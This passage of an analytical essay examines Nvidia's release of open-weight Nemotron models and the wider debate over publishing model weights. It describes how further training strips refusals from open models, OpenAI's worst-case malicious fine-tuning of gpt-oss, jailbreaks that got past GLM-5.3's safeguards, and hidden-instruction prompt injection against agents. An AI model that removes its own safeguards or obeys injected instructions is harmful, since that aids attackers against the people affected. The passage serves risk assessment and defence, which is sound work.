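Nvidia has a stronger reason than Meta had to keep publishing. When a bank ran Llama on rented machines, Meta earned nothing, but Nvidia had probably sold the chips in them. Still, Meta's case shows that a company's sincere commitment to open models can end as soon as it sees a better use for its best model.

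### Stability AI gave away its own product

Stability AI, a London start-up, followed the same strategy without having another profitable product. In August 2022 it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed with academic researchers and the company Runway. The weights were free, and the model was small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Stability tried to make money by selling access through its website and to other developers.

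Stability's customers could get the same images from dozens of competing sites or make them at home. Forbes reported in March 2024 that Stability had expected about $11 million of revenue in 2023 but was on course to spend about $99 million on rented computing and $54 million on wages and other costs. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive that month. Bad management probably contributed to the crisis, so free weights don't explain all of it. The company later found new investors and began to charge larger businesses for commercial use of its newer models.

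In the worked example's terms, Stability was the model's seller and charged nothing for it, while the owners of the hardware collected the profit. Stability spent much of its computing budget on the use of Nvidia GPUs. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left to found Black Forest Labs, which in 2024 published the weights of two versions of its first image model, FLUX.1, and sold a third, the best, only as a service.

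Nvidia isn't in Stability's position, but many of the companies it relies on for good open models are. Nvidia seems to recognize this, warning in its July filing that future demand may depend on whether its customers, "including those developing open models", can earn enough to keep investing in computing.

### What would change Nvidia's choice?

Nvidia has already planned some of the spending. Its July filing lists $29 billion of cloud contracts: $3 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $8 billion in 2028, $7 billion in 2029, $6 billion in 2030, $4 billion in 2031 and $1 billion later. Nvidia now says these contracts support research on its open models and self-driving software, so WIRED's report looks more plausible than it did from the October 2025 filing alone. But Nvidia doesn't say how much goes to self-driving software, and it could use the same machines to train models it keeps to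 itself.

Nvidia can easily afford to keep giving models away. Kress calls returning money to shareholders a "super top priority", and Nvidia still has authority to buy back $227.3 billion of its shares, which she intends to use by the end of fiscal 2028. Kisner expects her to invest a little more conservatively than Huang did. If shareholders objected to free models, it would more likely be because the models harmed Nvidia's investments than because of their cost.

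Nvidia would have the most reason to stop giving away models if it lost its lead in chips, because free models would then mainly help its competitors. It wouldn't necessarily stop, though. It might first release only versions tuned for its own chips, or go back to a license it writes itself. That would be awkward given Huang's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware.

If Nvidia ran a large paid model service and charged by the token for its best Nemotron, every free copy of that model would compete with the service. Nvidia would then be in the position Meta is in now. Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with smaller clouds don't create this conflict, because Nvidia earns money from them when customers use computing, whichever model they run.

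Legal liability could also make Nvidia more cautious. Authors sued it in 2024 for allegedly training earlier models on pirated books, and publishing training data makes such claims easier to check. If courts held developers responsible for harm that others do with downloaded weights, Nvidia would be an obvious target, with a market value of about $3.7 trillion in mid-November, and it would have more to lose than a start-up. The threat looks small so far, since the lawsuits Nvidia describes in the July filing are all from shareholders and it has set aside no money for them.

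Antitrust law could encourage Nvidia to keep its models open or lead it to stop publishing them. In the United States, a competitor that sues over prices below cost must generally show that the seller is likely to recover its losses later. Such a case against Nvidia would be difficult because it would recover its losses in a different market, by selling chips. Regulators would have a simpler complaint if Nvidia made its models or Hugging Face work badly on other companies' hardware. That gives Nvidia a reason to keep both open, especially since opposition from regulators in several countries led it to abandon its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022. But regulators might also object to one company controlling the chips, the free models and the main site for sharing them, and Nvidia could then decide that publishing models isn't worth the regulatory trouble.

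A complete reversal is less likely than a partial one. Nvidia could keep publishing Lightning and Super while selling Ultra as a service, much as Black Forest Labs did with its image models. It would still have free models to help sell its hardware and could still call itself a supporter of open AI.

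## Why do some people want the weights of capable models withheld?

If Nvidia decided that one of its published models was dangerous, it could stop releasing new models, but it couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded. People who want weights withheld start from this fact, which Nvidia also accepts. They disagree with Nvidia about which models are dangerous enough for this to matter, and about how much safety openness provides in return.

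### Which models do the proposals cover?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for restriction. It argued that some forthcoming foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, might be too risky to publish, at least at first. It also argued that developers could pursue many of the goals of open source in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access.

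Most later proposals cover only highly capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) that it had never called for a ban on open weights. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, and welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. He thinks the test results should settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones.

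Some researchers would withhold particular abilities instead of whole models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, tests among other things whether an agent can get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The paper recommends that developers suppress that ability in every model but allow tiered access to others, such as operating laboratory robots, because these have many legitimate uses.

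Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed scheme in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it on behalf of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. The scheme sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model, should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should hold back a red one. The danger threshold is lower for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still block some misuse after launch.

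### What a developer gives up

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has published, so it can be better to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of 1 per month for a year but has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does 100 of harm, spread over the year. A month of either testing or use would reveal the danger. A developer who publishes the weights immediately can expect benefits of 12 minus harm of 5, or 7. A developer who tests for a month and publishes only if the model is safe can expect 0.95 × 11, or about 10.5.

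A developer facing the same danger with a closed model would do better to launch at once. If the danger appeared in the first month, the developer could withdraw the model after about 8 units of harm, so launching at once is worth about 11. In reality, tests miss things and nobody knows the probabilities. The example also assumes that people couldn't get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If they could, publishing would add almost no harm, and a month of testing would only delay the benefits.

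The developer also can't monitor how people use the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on a stranger's computer. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace an attack back to whoever used the model, or ensure that generated text and images are labeled as AI-made, since users can remove the labeling.

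The third loss concerns the safeguards inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Researchers have shown repeatedly that a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals. A company can even remove them by accident when it trains a model on harmless data for its own purposes. According to Tse and colleagues, the difference between what a model will do with and without its safeguards grows as models get larger.

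Few people have the skills to remove a model's safeguards well, but once a skilled team publishes its altered version, people with no special knowledge can download it. The size of the largest models gives some protection, because running them takes expensive hardware. That protection is weaker for a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a single rented server with several data-center GPUs.

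Closed models are also vulnerable. Users sometimes trick them into helping with an attack, but a developer that discovers a trick can block it for everyone the same day. Some developers let customers pay to train the models further, which can weaken safeguards. Thieves could also steal the weights, which would leave the developer in the same position as one that had published them.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

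Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out the worst that someone could do with the larger one. Developers had usually reported how often a new open model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

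They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Playing this role, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none and kept its general abilities. Next they trained it to be as good as possible at hacking exercises and at biology, where it could use a web browser. They compared it with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse.

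The biology tests covered skills such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and knowing things that practitioners rarely write down. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On another set of tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still well below human experts at finding errors in protocols, and it was worse than o3 at hacking.

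Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a group of the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below it too. OpenAI then published the weights.

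This was a much better test than counting refusals, but its two comparisons err in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already freely available. The comparison with o3 may understate what gpt-oss added, because it used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had. An attacker would have had to get around o3's safeguards and might have obtained less from it.

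*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a more worrying interpretation of OpenAI's results. On tests of unwritten biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. The best open and closed models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A new model can add little either because all the models are weak or because several are already strong, and the second reason is much less reassuring. The results also date from August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

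### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Further training can easily bring back an ability that a developer has only suppressed, but adding knowledge the model never had should be harder. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text, then trying to undo the effect with further training.

Tse and colleagues, who review this study and similar ones, call filtering one of the most durable defenses available. Models trained on filtered text resisted such attempts far better than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something seem mostly to hide the knowledge, and researchers have undone the best of them with very little extra training.

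A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that a user provides or that it finds with a search tool, and many people now use models as agents with access to the web. Nobody can yet reliably tell which texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model learns to attack software largely from the same material that teaches it to write and repair software.

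OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings above, because half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from. The comparison shows that cutting back on biology data isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer removes the dangerous parts almost completely.

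### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but let selected security companies examine it for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor its work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can alter the model.

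*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of those safeguards done for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but never worked against Anthropic's own protected models. The paper also rates GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. The researchers had first seen that ability about five months earlier in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations.

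Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is useful. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multistage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better. Counting a single success is lenient, but a real attacker can also keep trying until something works.

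These tests show that the concern is no longer hypothetical for cybersecurity, though they don't show how many real attacks GLM-5.3 has made possible. For biology, there is less public evidence about current open models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If one developer withholds a dangerous model and others publish theirs as soon as they catch up, the public gains perhaps half a year to prepare.

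### How much does one release add?

Supporters of open models usually reply that critics blame the models for dangers that would exist without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method on this reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It assesses marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses deal with it. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and how uncertain the assumptions are.

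An open model that writes convincing scam emails may pose little marginal risk, even though the scams do a lot of damage. Criminals can already write these emails themselves or use a closed model, and a spam filter that checks the sender's address works the same whoever wrote the text. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to studies of cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they found the research insufficient to say how much risk open models added. People who seemed to disagree had often examined different steps of the method.

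That finding gives each side only limited support. A lack of evidence that a release adds harm doesn't show that the release is safe, and because a release can't be undone, it matters a good deal who has the burden of proof. OpenAI accepted that burden for gpt-oss, and gave extra weight to marginal risk because it would have no useful way to intervene after release.

The method also allows small increases in danger to add up when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the danger from those already available, and everyone considers 5% acceptable. After 14 releases the danger has nearly doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), even though every developer passed the test. Tse and colleagues, who raise this problem, recommend that developers periodically review the total as well. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in a particular year, would help, but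 it would penalize a developer for risks that its competitors had already created.

The risk an open model adds also depends on whether attackers can use the closed models it is compared with. A closed model may be able to plan an attack, but if its safeguards hold, attackers can't use that ability, and an open model of equal strength would add a great deal to what they can do. The fairest comparison for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is therefore with the models an attacker could actually have used, even though it was behind the best closed models in August.

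### Defenders and the danger of a few owners

In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other organizations, including Microsoft, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. Z.ai made a similar argument for GLM-5.3. It wants small security teams and open-source developers to have tools that a few closed companies would otherwise control.

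Anthropic's experience partly supports this and partly undermines it. Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so capable models do help defenders. But they did this without the weights becoming public, and they started before attackers had anything similar. The drawback is that Anthropic chose the participants, and a hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be chosen.

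Whether wide access favors defenders also depends on the field, and the answer for software could well be the opposite of the answer for biology. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines. Amodei thinks biology could be very different, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense takes years. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Neither he nor the letter's signers offer measurements that would settle the question.

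Safety researchers have a separate reason to want open weights. Some research on how models work inside, and on how to make them behave reliably, requires direct access to the weights. Developers could give vetted researchers this access privately, as Seger and colleagues proposed, but a company might be reluctant to give it to its harshest critics.

Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. If three companies control the only capable models, they can decide who uses them and on what terms, and a government can pressure all three. Open weights weaken that control, but people who download a very large model still need hardware to run it, and that hardware comes from a few companies, especially Nvidia. Restricting only the most dangerous models would leave the great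 majority of open models available. It would also limit control of the most valuable abilities to the fewest people, so the concern about concentrated power would partly remain.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts some of the dangers, including that open models have no "kill switch", but still opposes a ban. He argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese ones would spread further and the dangers would grow. He therefore wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to safer American open models that can compete with Chinese ones. This could give law-abiding users better models and make it easier for the two countries to agree on common rules, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing the least protected model available.

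danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, thinks the urgent danger is AI that improves itself beyond human control. Open models are too weak for that and the leading labs' unreleased models are much closer, so regulators should stop the labs' most advanced work first. The writer works for a company that serves open models, and says so. Tse and colleagues also found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. But neither point answers the concern about misuse, which needs only a model that is good enough to help a criminal.

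### Does inspection make open models safer?

Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro, as ByteByteGo paraphrases him, says openness usually improves safety, which is a stronger claim than that its benefits outweigh its risks. He argues that openness lets many outsiders examine a technology and find its faults, much as the open internet's users have helped to make it sturdier. His colleague Chris Alexiuk made much the same argument in The Sequence's *NVIDIA’s Chris Alexiuk Talks About Nemotron, GPUs and Agentic AI*, when the interviewer asked why Nemotron exists.

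The claim is based on an analogy with open-source software, where a programmer can read the code, find the faulty line and propose a correction. But weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading them. With the weights, outsiders can run as many private tests as they like, measure what happens inside the model as it works, and train it further to see what it could do if misused. This access is valuable. For example, Wallace and colleagues could not have run their worst-case test through an ordinary paid service.

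However, many useful tests don't need the weights. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in material it was reading. No publicly available attack succeeded. CAISI judged the model probably more robust than other open models but less robust than American closed models, which it had tested the same way without publishing anything.

Outsiders can learn more from inspecting Nemotron than most open models, because Nvidia also publishes much of the training data. They can search that data for bias, errors or hazardous biology, and can often work out where a problem came from. This makes Catanzaro's claim stronger for Nvidia's releases than for weights alone.

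Making a model safer requires fixing flaws as well as finding them. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but when the developer of an open model publishes a new version, old copies keep the flaw until their owners replace them. Open-source software has the same problem and has still become reasonably secure. Most people who run a web server, for example, want to keep intruders out, so they have a reason to install the fix.

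Whether users will replace a flawed model depends on whom the flaw harms. If researchers discover that a model is easy to hijack or gives bad medical advice, a hospital that uses it will want the corrected version. Some users will be slow to update, and many products may share the flaw because they are built on the same model, but openness can work here much as Catanzaro describes. If the problem is that the model helps people attack hospitals, its most dangerous users would keep the old copy because the flaw is useful to them. By inspecting the model, researchers can warn everyone else and help improve the next one, but they can't fix the copies those users keep.

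### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer than their public argument suggests. On July 22, 2026, the news site Axios published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed OpenAI and Google among the companies that had signed the letter in defense of open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that hadn't signed. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI's behavior is consistent if it supports publishing models only up to some level of danger, which is roughly what Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

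Nvidia and the letter's other signers concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He and the signers all oppose a general ban. Z.ai delayed the release of its own weights for safety tests, and its framework with Concordia AI calls for suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, also treats releases as irreversible and suggests judging them by their marginal risk.

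The letter's signers and Amodei differ over what a developer should do when tests are inconclusive. The signers want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, while Amodei wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm can be reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw it, but an open model's weights may already be on thousands of computers by then, and any restriction that follows can apply only to the next model.

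## Does the commercial motive change the safety argument?

When tests leave it unclear how dangerous a Nemotron model is, Nvidia has to decide whether to publish it, and Nvidia earns more when people use more AI. That commercial interest can affect how much danger the company accepts and which dangers it looks for, though it can't make open weights safe or dangerous. Free models can also change how closed labs behave.

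### Who pays for misuse?

Giving away models helps Nvidia sell hardware, because customers who don't pay for software have more money for chips, according to Bill Wong, a research fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending*. But if a criminal uses a free model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists call this an externality, and their usual example is a factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage. This suggests that Nvidia might publish a model that society would be better off without, though Wong doesn't draw that conclusion.

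Let G be Nvidia's gain from publishing a model, and B the net gain to everyone else, leaving misuse aside. H is the expected harm from misuse that the release adds, and s is the share of that harm that Nvidia bears itself, for instance through lawsuits or lost sales. Nvidia gains from publishing if

G > s × H,

but society as a whole gains only if

G + B > H.

In the worked example with one chip seller and one model seller, the chip seller gains 1,125 (G) when models become free, and the model seller loses 900. Users gain about 562 from the lower price and the extra units they buy. B is therefore about −338, and society gains about 787 before any misuse. If the chip seller bears 5% of the harm, it profits from the release until the expected harm reaches 22,500, but the release benefits society only if that harm is below 787.

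Most of that difference comes from the low value of s. But even if the chip seller had to pay for all the harm, it would publish at any level of harm up to 1,125, because it counts the model seller's lost profit as its own gain. Liability for misuse would therefore greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Nvidia can also publish too little. The example leaves out benefits that nobody pays Nvidia for, such as research that uses the weights, and a company that ignores other people's losses will tend to ignore these too. Suppose a specialized biology model would earn Nvidia 10, bring everyone else 500 and cause 300 of harm. Nvidia would bear 5% of the harm, or 15, which is more than it would earn, so it keeps the model private, although publishing it would leave society 210 better off. So we can't conclude from the argument that Nvidia releases too much overall, only that its profit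 is a poor guide to whether a release is a good idea.

Closed labs don't bear all the harm from misuse of their models either, but because they control access, the harm is probably smaller and they probably bear a larger share of it.

### What does Nvidia test before a release?

If this argument describes Nvidia well, we would expect the company to test more thoroughly for faults that hurt its customers than for abilities that could hurt other people. Its published documents show roughly that pattern.

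*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's general process. Staff rate each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and its independence from human control, and the highest rating becomes the model's overall level. A model at level 5 needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues list four possible hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They also accept that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce the risk once people can download a model.

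They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and write that Nvidia was developing none in August 2025. An open model that only equaled the best closed one would not meet this definition, even though releasing it would put those abilities beyond any developer's control for the first time. Such a model could still reach level 5 because its abilities are open-ended. But the safety card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in August 2026, gives no level.

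The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and "observability", each rated from 1 to 4. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, and no part of the formula counts how many people are harmed. A hazard with a very low probability gets 1 point for likelihood, so it can't score above 16 even if it would kill millions. A common fault that instantly and permanently destroys one user's files, without warning, could score 64. Simkin and colleagues say that comparing scores matters more than their exact values, but here the comparison is misleading. They also promise to test frontier models against extreme scenarios, which would help, but Nvidia doesn't count its own models as frontier models.

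The results Nvidia publishes for particular models cover only some of the hazards it lists. On Lightning's safety card, Nvidia reports that it used a smaller "guard" model to remove harmful material from the training data, scanned the data for child sexual abuse material, and evaluated the finished model on two sets of content-safety examples. The card lists no test of hacking or weapons skills. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia (2026) gives scores in programming, science, customer service, web research and several other kinds of work, but none of the listed tests measures how much the model would help an attacker. Nvidia asks developers who use Ultra to address "unforeseen product misuse". A bank or a software company can act on that request, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it won't.

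Nvidia describes a more demanding piece of safety work in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the model's technical report. An AI agent that reads a patient's notes or a job application may find an instruction that an attacker has hidden there, such as an order to send private data elsewhere. To teach Ultra to ignore such instructions, Nvidia had one Nemotron model rewrite each of them until a second, smaller model followed it, then trained Ultra on only the attacks that worked. This training helps protect a hospital that runs Ultra, and its patients, but it doesn't protect people whom Ultra's own user wants to attack.

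Nvidia's recent work on risk is also mainly for customers. In October 2026 it published guidance with Microsoft on the risks companies take on when they use open-weight models, and on December 1 it announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing those risks. The guidance does cover misuse. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce misuse in Lightning, using 500 dangerous requests about topics such as weapons and attacks. Extra training cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 with step-by-step reasoning turned on, and from 56.4 to 38.1 with it off. The model also refused more harmless requests, 12.5% instead of 8% with reasoning on.

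Scale AI sells this kind of training, so it has reason to show a large improvement. Still, the results suggest that Lightning could have behaved a good deal more safely when Nvidia released it. But they only cover whether the model refuses. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is much closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Nvidia may run such tests without publishing them. The tests might also show little added risk, since attackers can already download models much more capable than Nemotron. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI's researchers assumed for their hypothetical attacker would be less than 0.02% of Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter.

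A published worst-case test would be more valuable for Nemotron 4. Cybersecurity companies have joined the coalition that supplies data and expertise for it, so the new models may be considerably better at security work, including attacks.

### Both sides accuse each other of self-interest

Henriques (2026) writes in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* that "Jensen Huang is being deified and vilified all at once." Much of the argument about open models has been similarly personal, with each side pointing out what the other stands to gain.

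The case against Nvidia is that it gives away models for commercial reasons. The Daily Upside remarks that the company didn't reach its size through "pure digital altruism", and that free models take money that closed labs could spend on their own chips.

Huang made the opposite accusation against Anthropic. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that Dario Amodei believes "AI is so scary that only they should do it", Fortune reported. The next month, Amodei told Kantrowitz that this was an outrageous lie. In July 2026, Huang used his first post on X to support open weights. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) connects the post with a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. At a San Francisco conference that September, Amodei repeated his call to slow AI development, while Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according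 to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

Each man was recommending something that could help his own company. Restrictions on open weights would spare Anthropic some cheap competition, and faster development sells more of Nvidia's chips. But their interests are not completely opposed. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic, and the testing rules that Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic's models.

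OpenAI's behavior is also hard to predict from its interests. On July 24, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter defending open weights. By July 27, OpenAI and Google had signed. OpenAI sells closed models, so its signature is a little more informative than Nvidia's, though bad publicity may have contributed to its decision to sign.

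None of this shows whether open weights are dangerous. A company's commercial interest makes its claims weaker evidence, because it would probably make them whether or not they were true. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Nvidia would call openness safe if it were safe, and a 90% chance if it weren't. Someone who thought openness was 50% likely to be safe should then raise that estimate to only about 51% on hearing Nvidia's claim. They shouldn't lower it, as people do when they treat Nvidia's profits as a reason to think openness is harmful. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's warnings.

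Arguments and measurements differ in how much they depend on the speaker's honesty. Anthropic had a commercial reason to pay for tests of GLM-5.3, for example, but CAISI and Irregular, which don't compete with Z.ai, also found the model unusually capable at cyberattacks.

Motive matters much more when a company decides what to measure. If Nvidia publishes tests of hijacking but not of help with weapons, outsiders can check every number it gives and still not learn whether the model helps with weapons. Motive also matters when a company decides whether its models have become too dangerous to publish. Someone might agree with everything Huang has said about the benefits of openness and still not want Nvidia to make that decision alone. For the same reason, closed labs shouldn't be the only judges of whether their competitors' models are safe.

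### Would withholding Nemotron change anything?

Hedlin's case for American open models relies partly on the claim that Chinese ones would spread anyway. A defender of Nvidia can use the same reasoning to argue that keeping Nemotron private protects nobody from misuse if attackers can already download something better.

This describes Nvidia's position well so far. Even when Nemotron 3 Ultra was new, it ranked below the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Part of Ultra's ability comes from the Chinese models. To teach it mathematics, Nvidia had DeepSeek V4 Pro solve about 95,000 problems several times each, and kept about 545,000 solutions that another model judged correct. Nvidia built some earlier Nemotron models directly on the weights of another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026).

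Competition from Chinese models also limits the harm from Nemotron more than it limits the benefits. Nemotron gives buyers who won't use Chinese models an alternative to DeepSeek, while criminals are unlikely to object to using DeepSeek itself.

A model can be weaker than its competitors and still be better for certain kinds of misuse. Nvidia reports that in one comparison Ultra produced text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6. Someone who wants to send personalized scam messages to a million people may care more about speed than ability. Smaller Chinese models are fast too, so Ultra's advantage is probably modest.

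The main reply is that every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Tse and colleagues worried about developers who each add a small amount of danger, but the problem remains even when each adds none. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and publishing any one of them would cause 100 units of harm. Once four have published, the fifth can truthfully say that its release adds no harm. If all five expect the others to publish, each can say the same in advance. Their individual contributions then add up to zero, although together they have caused all 100 units.

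One developer's refusal therefore achieves little unless others refuse too. This supports common rules more than singling out Nvidia. But a developer that releases the first model at a new level of danger can't use existing models as an excuse. At most, it can argue that someone else would soon have released one. If an equally dangerous Chinese model would have followed three months later, Nvidia would be responsible for three months of extra harm, and perhaps for helping the other developer get there sooner.

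Nvidia has not been first in general ability, but it could be first in a narrower skill. If a Nemotron model trailed Kimi on most tests but was better at finding software flaws, that skill would need a separate assessment.

### Do cheap models make closed labs more or less careful?

Free models can also affect safety by reducing the income of the closed labs that compete with them. These labs pay for safety research out of the same income and investment as everything else. A lab with plenty of money can also afford to delay a launch when a test gives a worrying result. If free models hold down prices, closed labs may have less money for safety research and less time to act on what they find.

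Free models could also give labs less reason to hurry, by shrinking the reward for being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can gain an advantage by neglecting safety. In its model, teams give up more safety when losing is much worse than winning. Free models could narrow that difference, though the paper's model is not about open weights. Suppose skipping a safety test raises a lab's chance of being first from 50% to 60% and adds 6 to the losses it expects from accidents. If being first is worth 100, the lab gains 10 by skipping the test and loses 6, so it skips it. If being first is worth only 50, it gains 5 and loses 6, so it does the test.

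In the example of the chip seller and the model seller, a free model never raises the closed seller's profit, but it makes that profit depend on staying ahead. The first 10 of extra value per unit over the free model adds 400 to the closed seller's profit, the next 10 adds 300, and the 10 after that adds 200. A free model close behind can therefore make a lab hurry even as it lowers what the lab can earn. The example has only one closed lab, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already put this kind of pressure on each other, so a free model may not add much.

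Nvidia's models put pressure mainly on prices for simpler work. Nvidia's *LLM Info* makes an economic case for using cheap, fast models for the routine steps of a long task, and doesn't claim that Nemotron tops the rankings. In August Nvidia released NeMo Switchyard, free software that sends each task to the most suitable model. Labs that lost their routine business this way would depend more on having the best model for hard problems, which would give them another reason to hurry.

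Labs might not take the lost money out of safety research, though. They would otherwise have spent some of it on the chips that worry Nvidia and some on more training. Outsiders have no good way to tell which budget a lab would cut first.

Both effects are probably small for now. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast at high prices that free models can't have left it very short of money. If free models did begin to put the labs under financial pressure, it isn't clear whether the overall effect on safety would be good or bad.

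### What would an agreement to slow down require?

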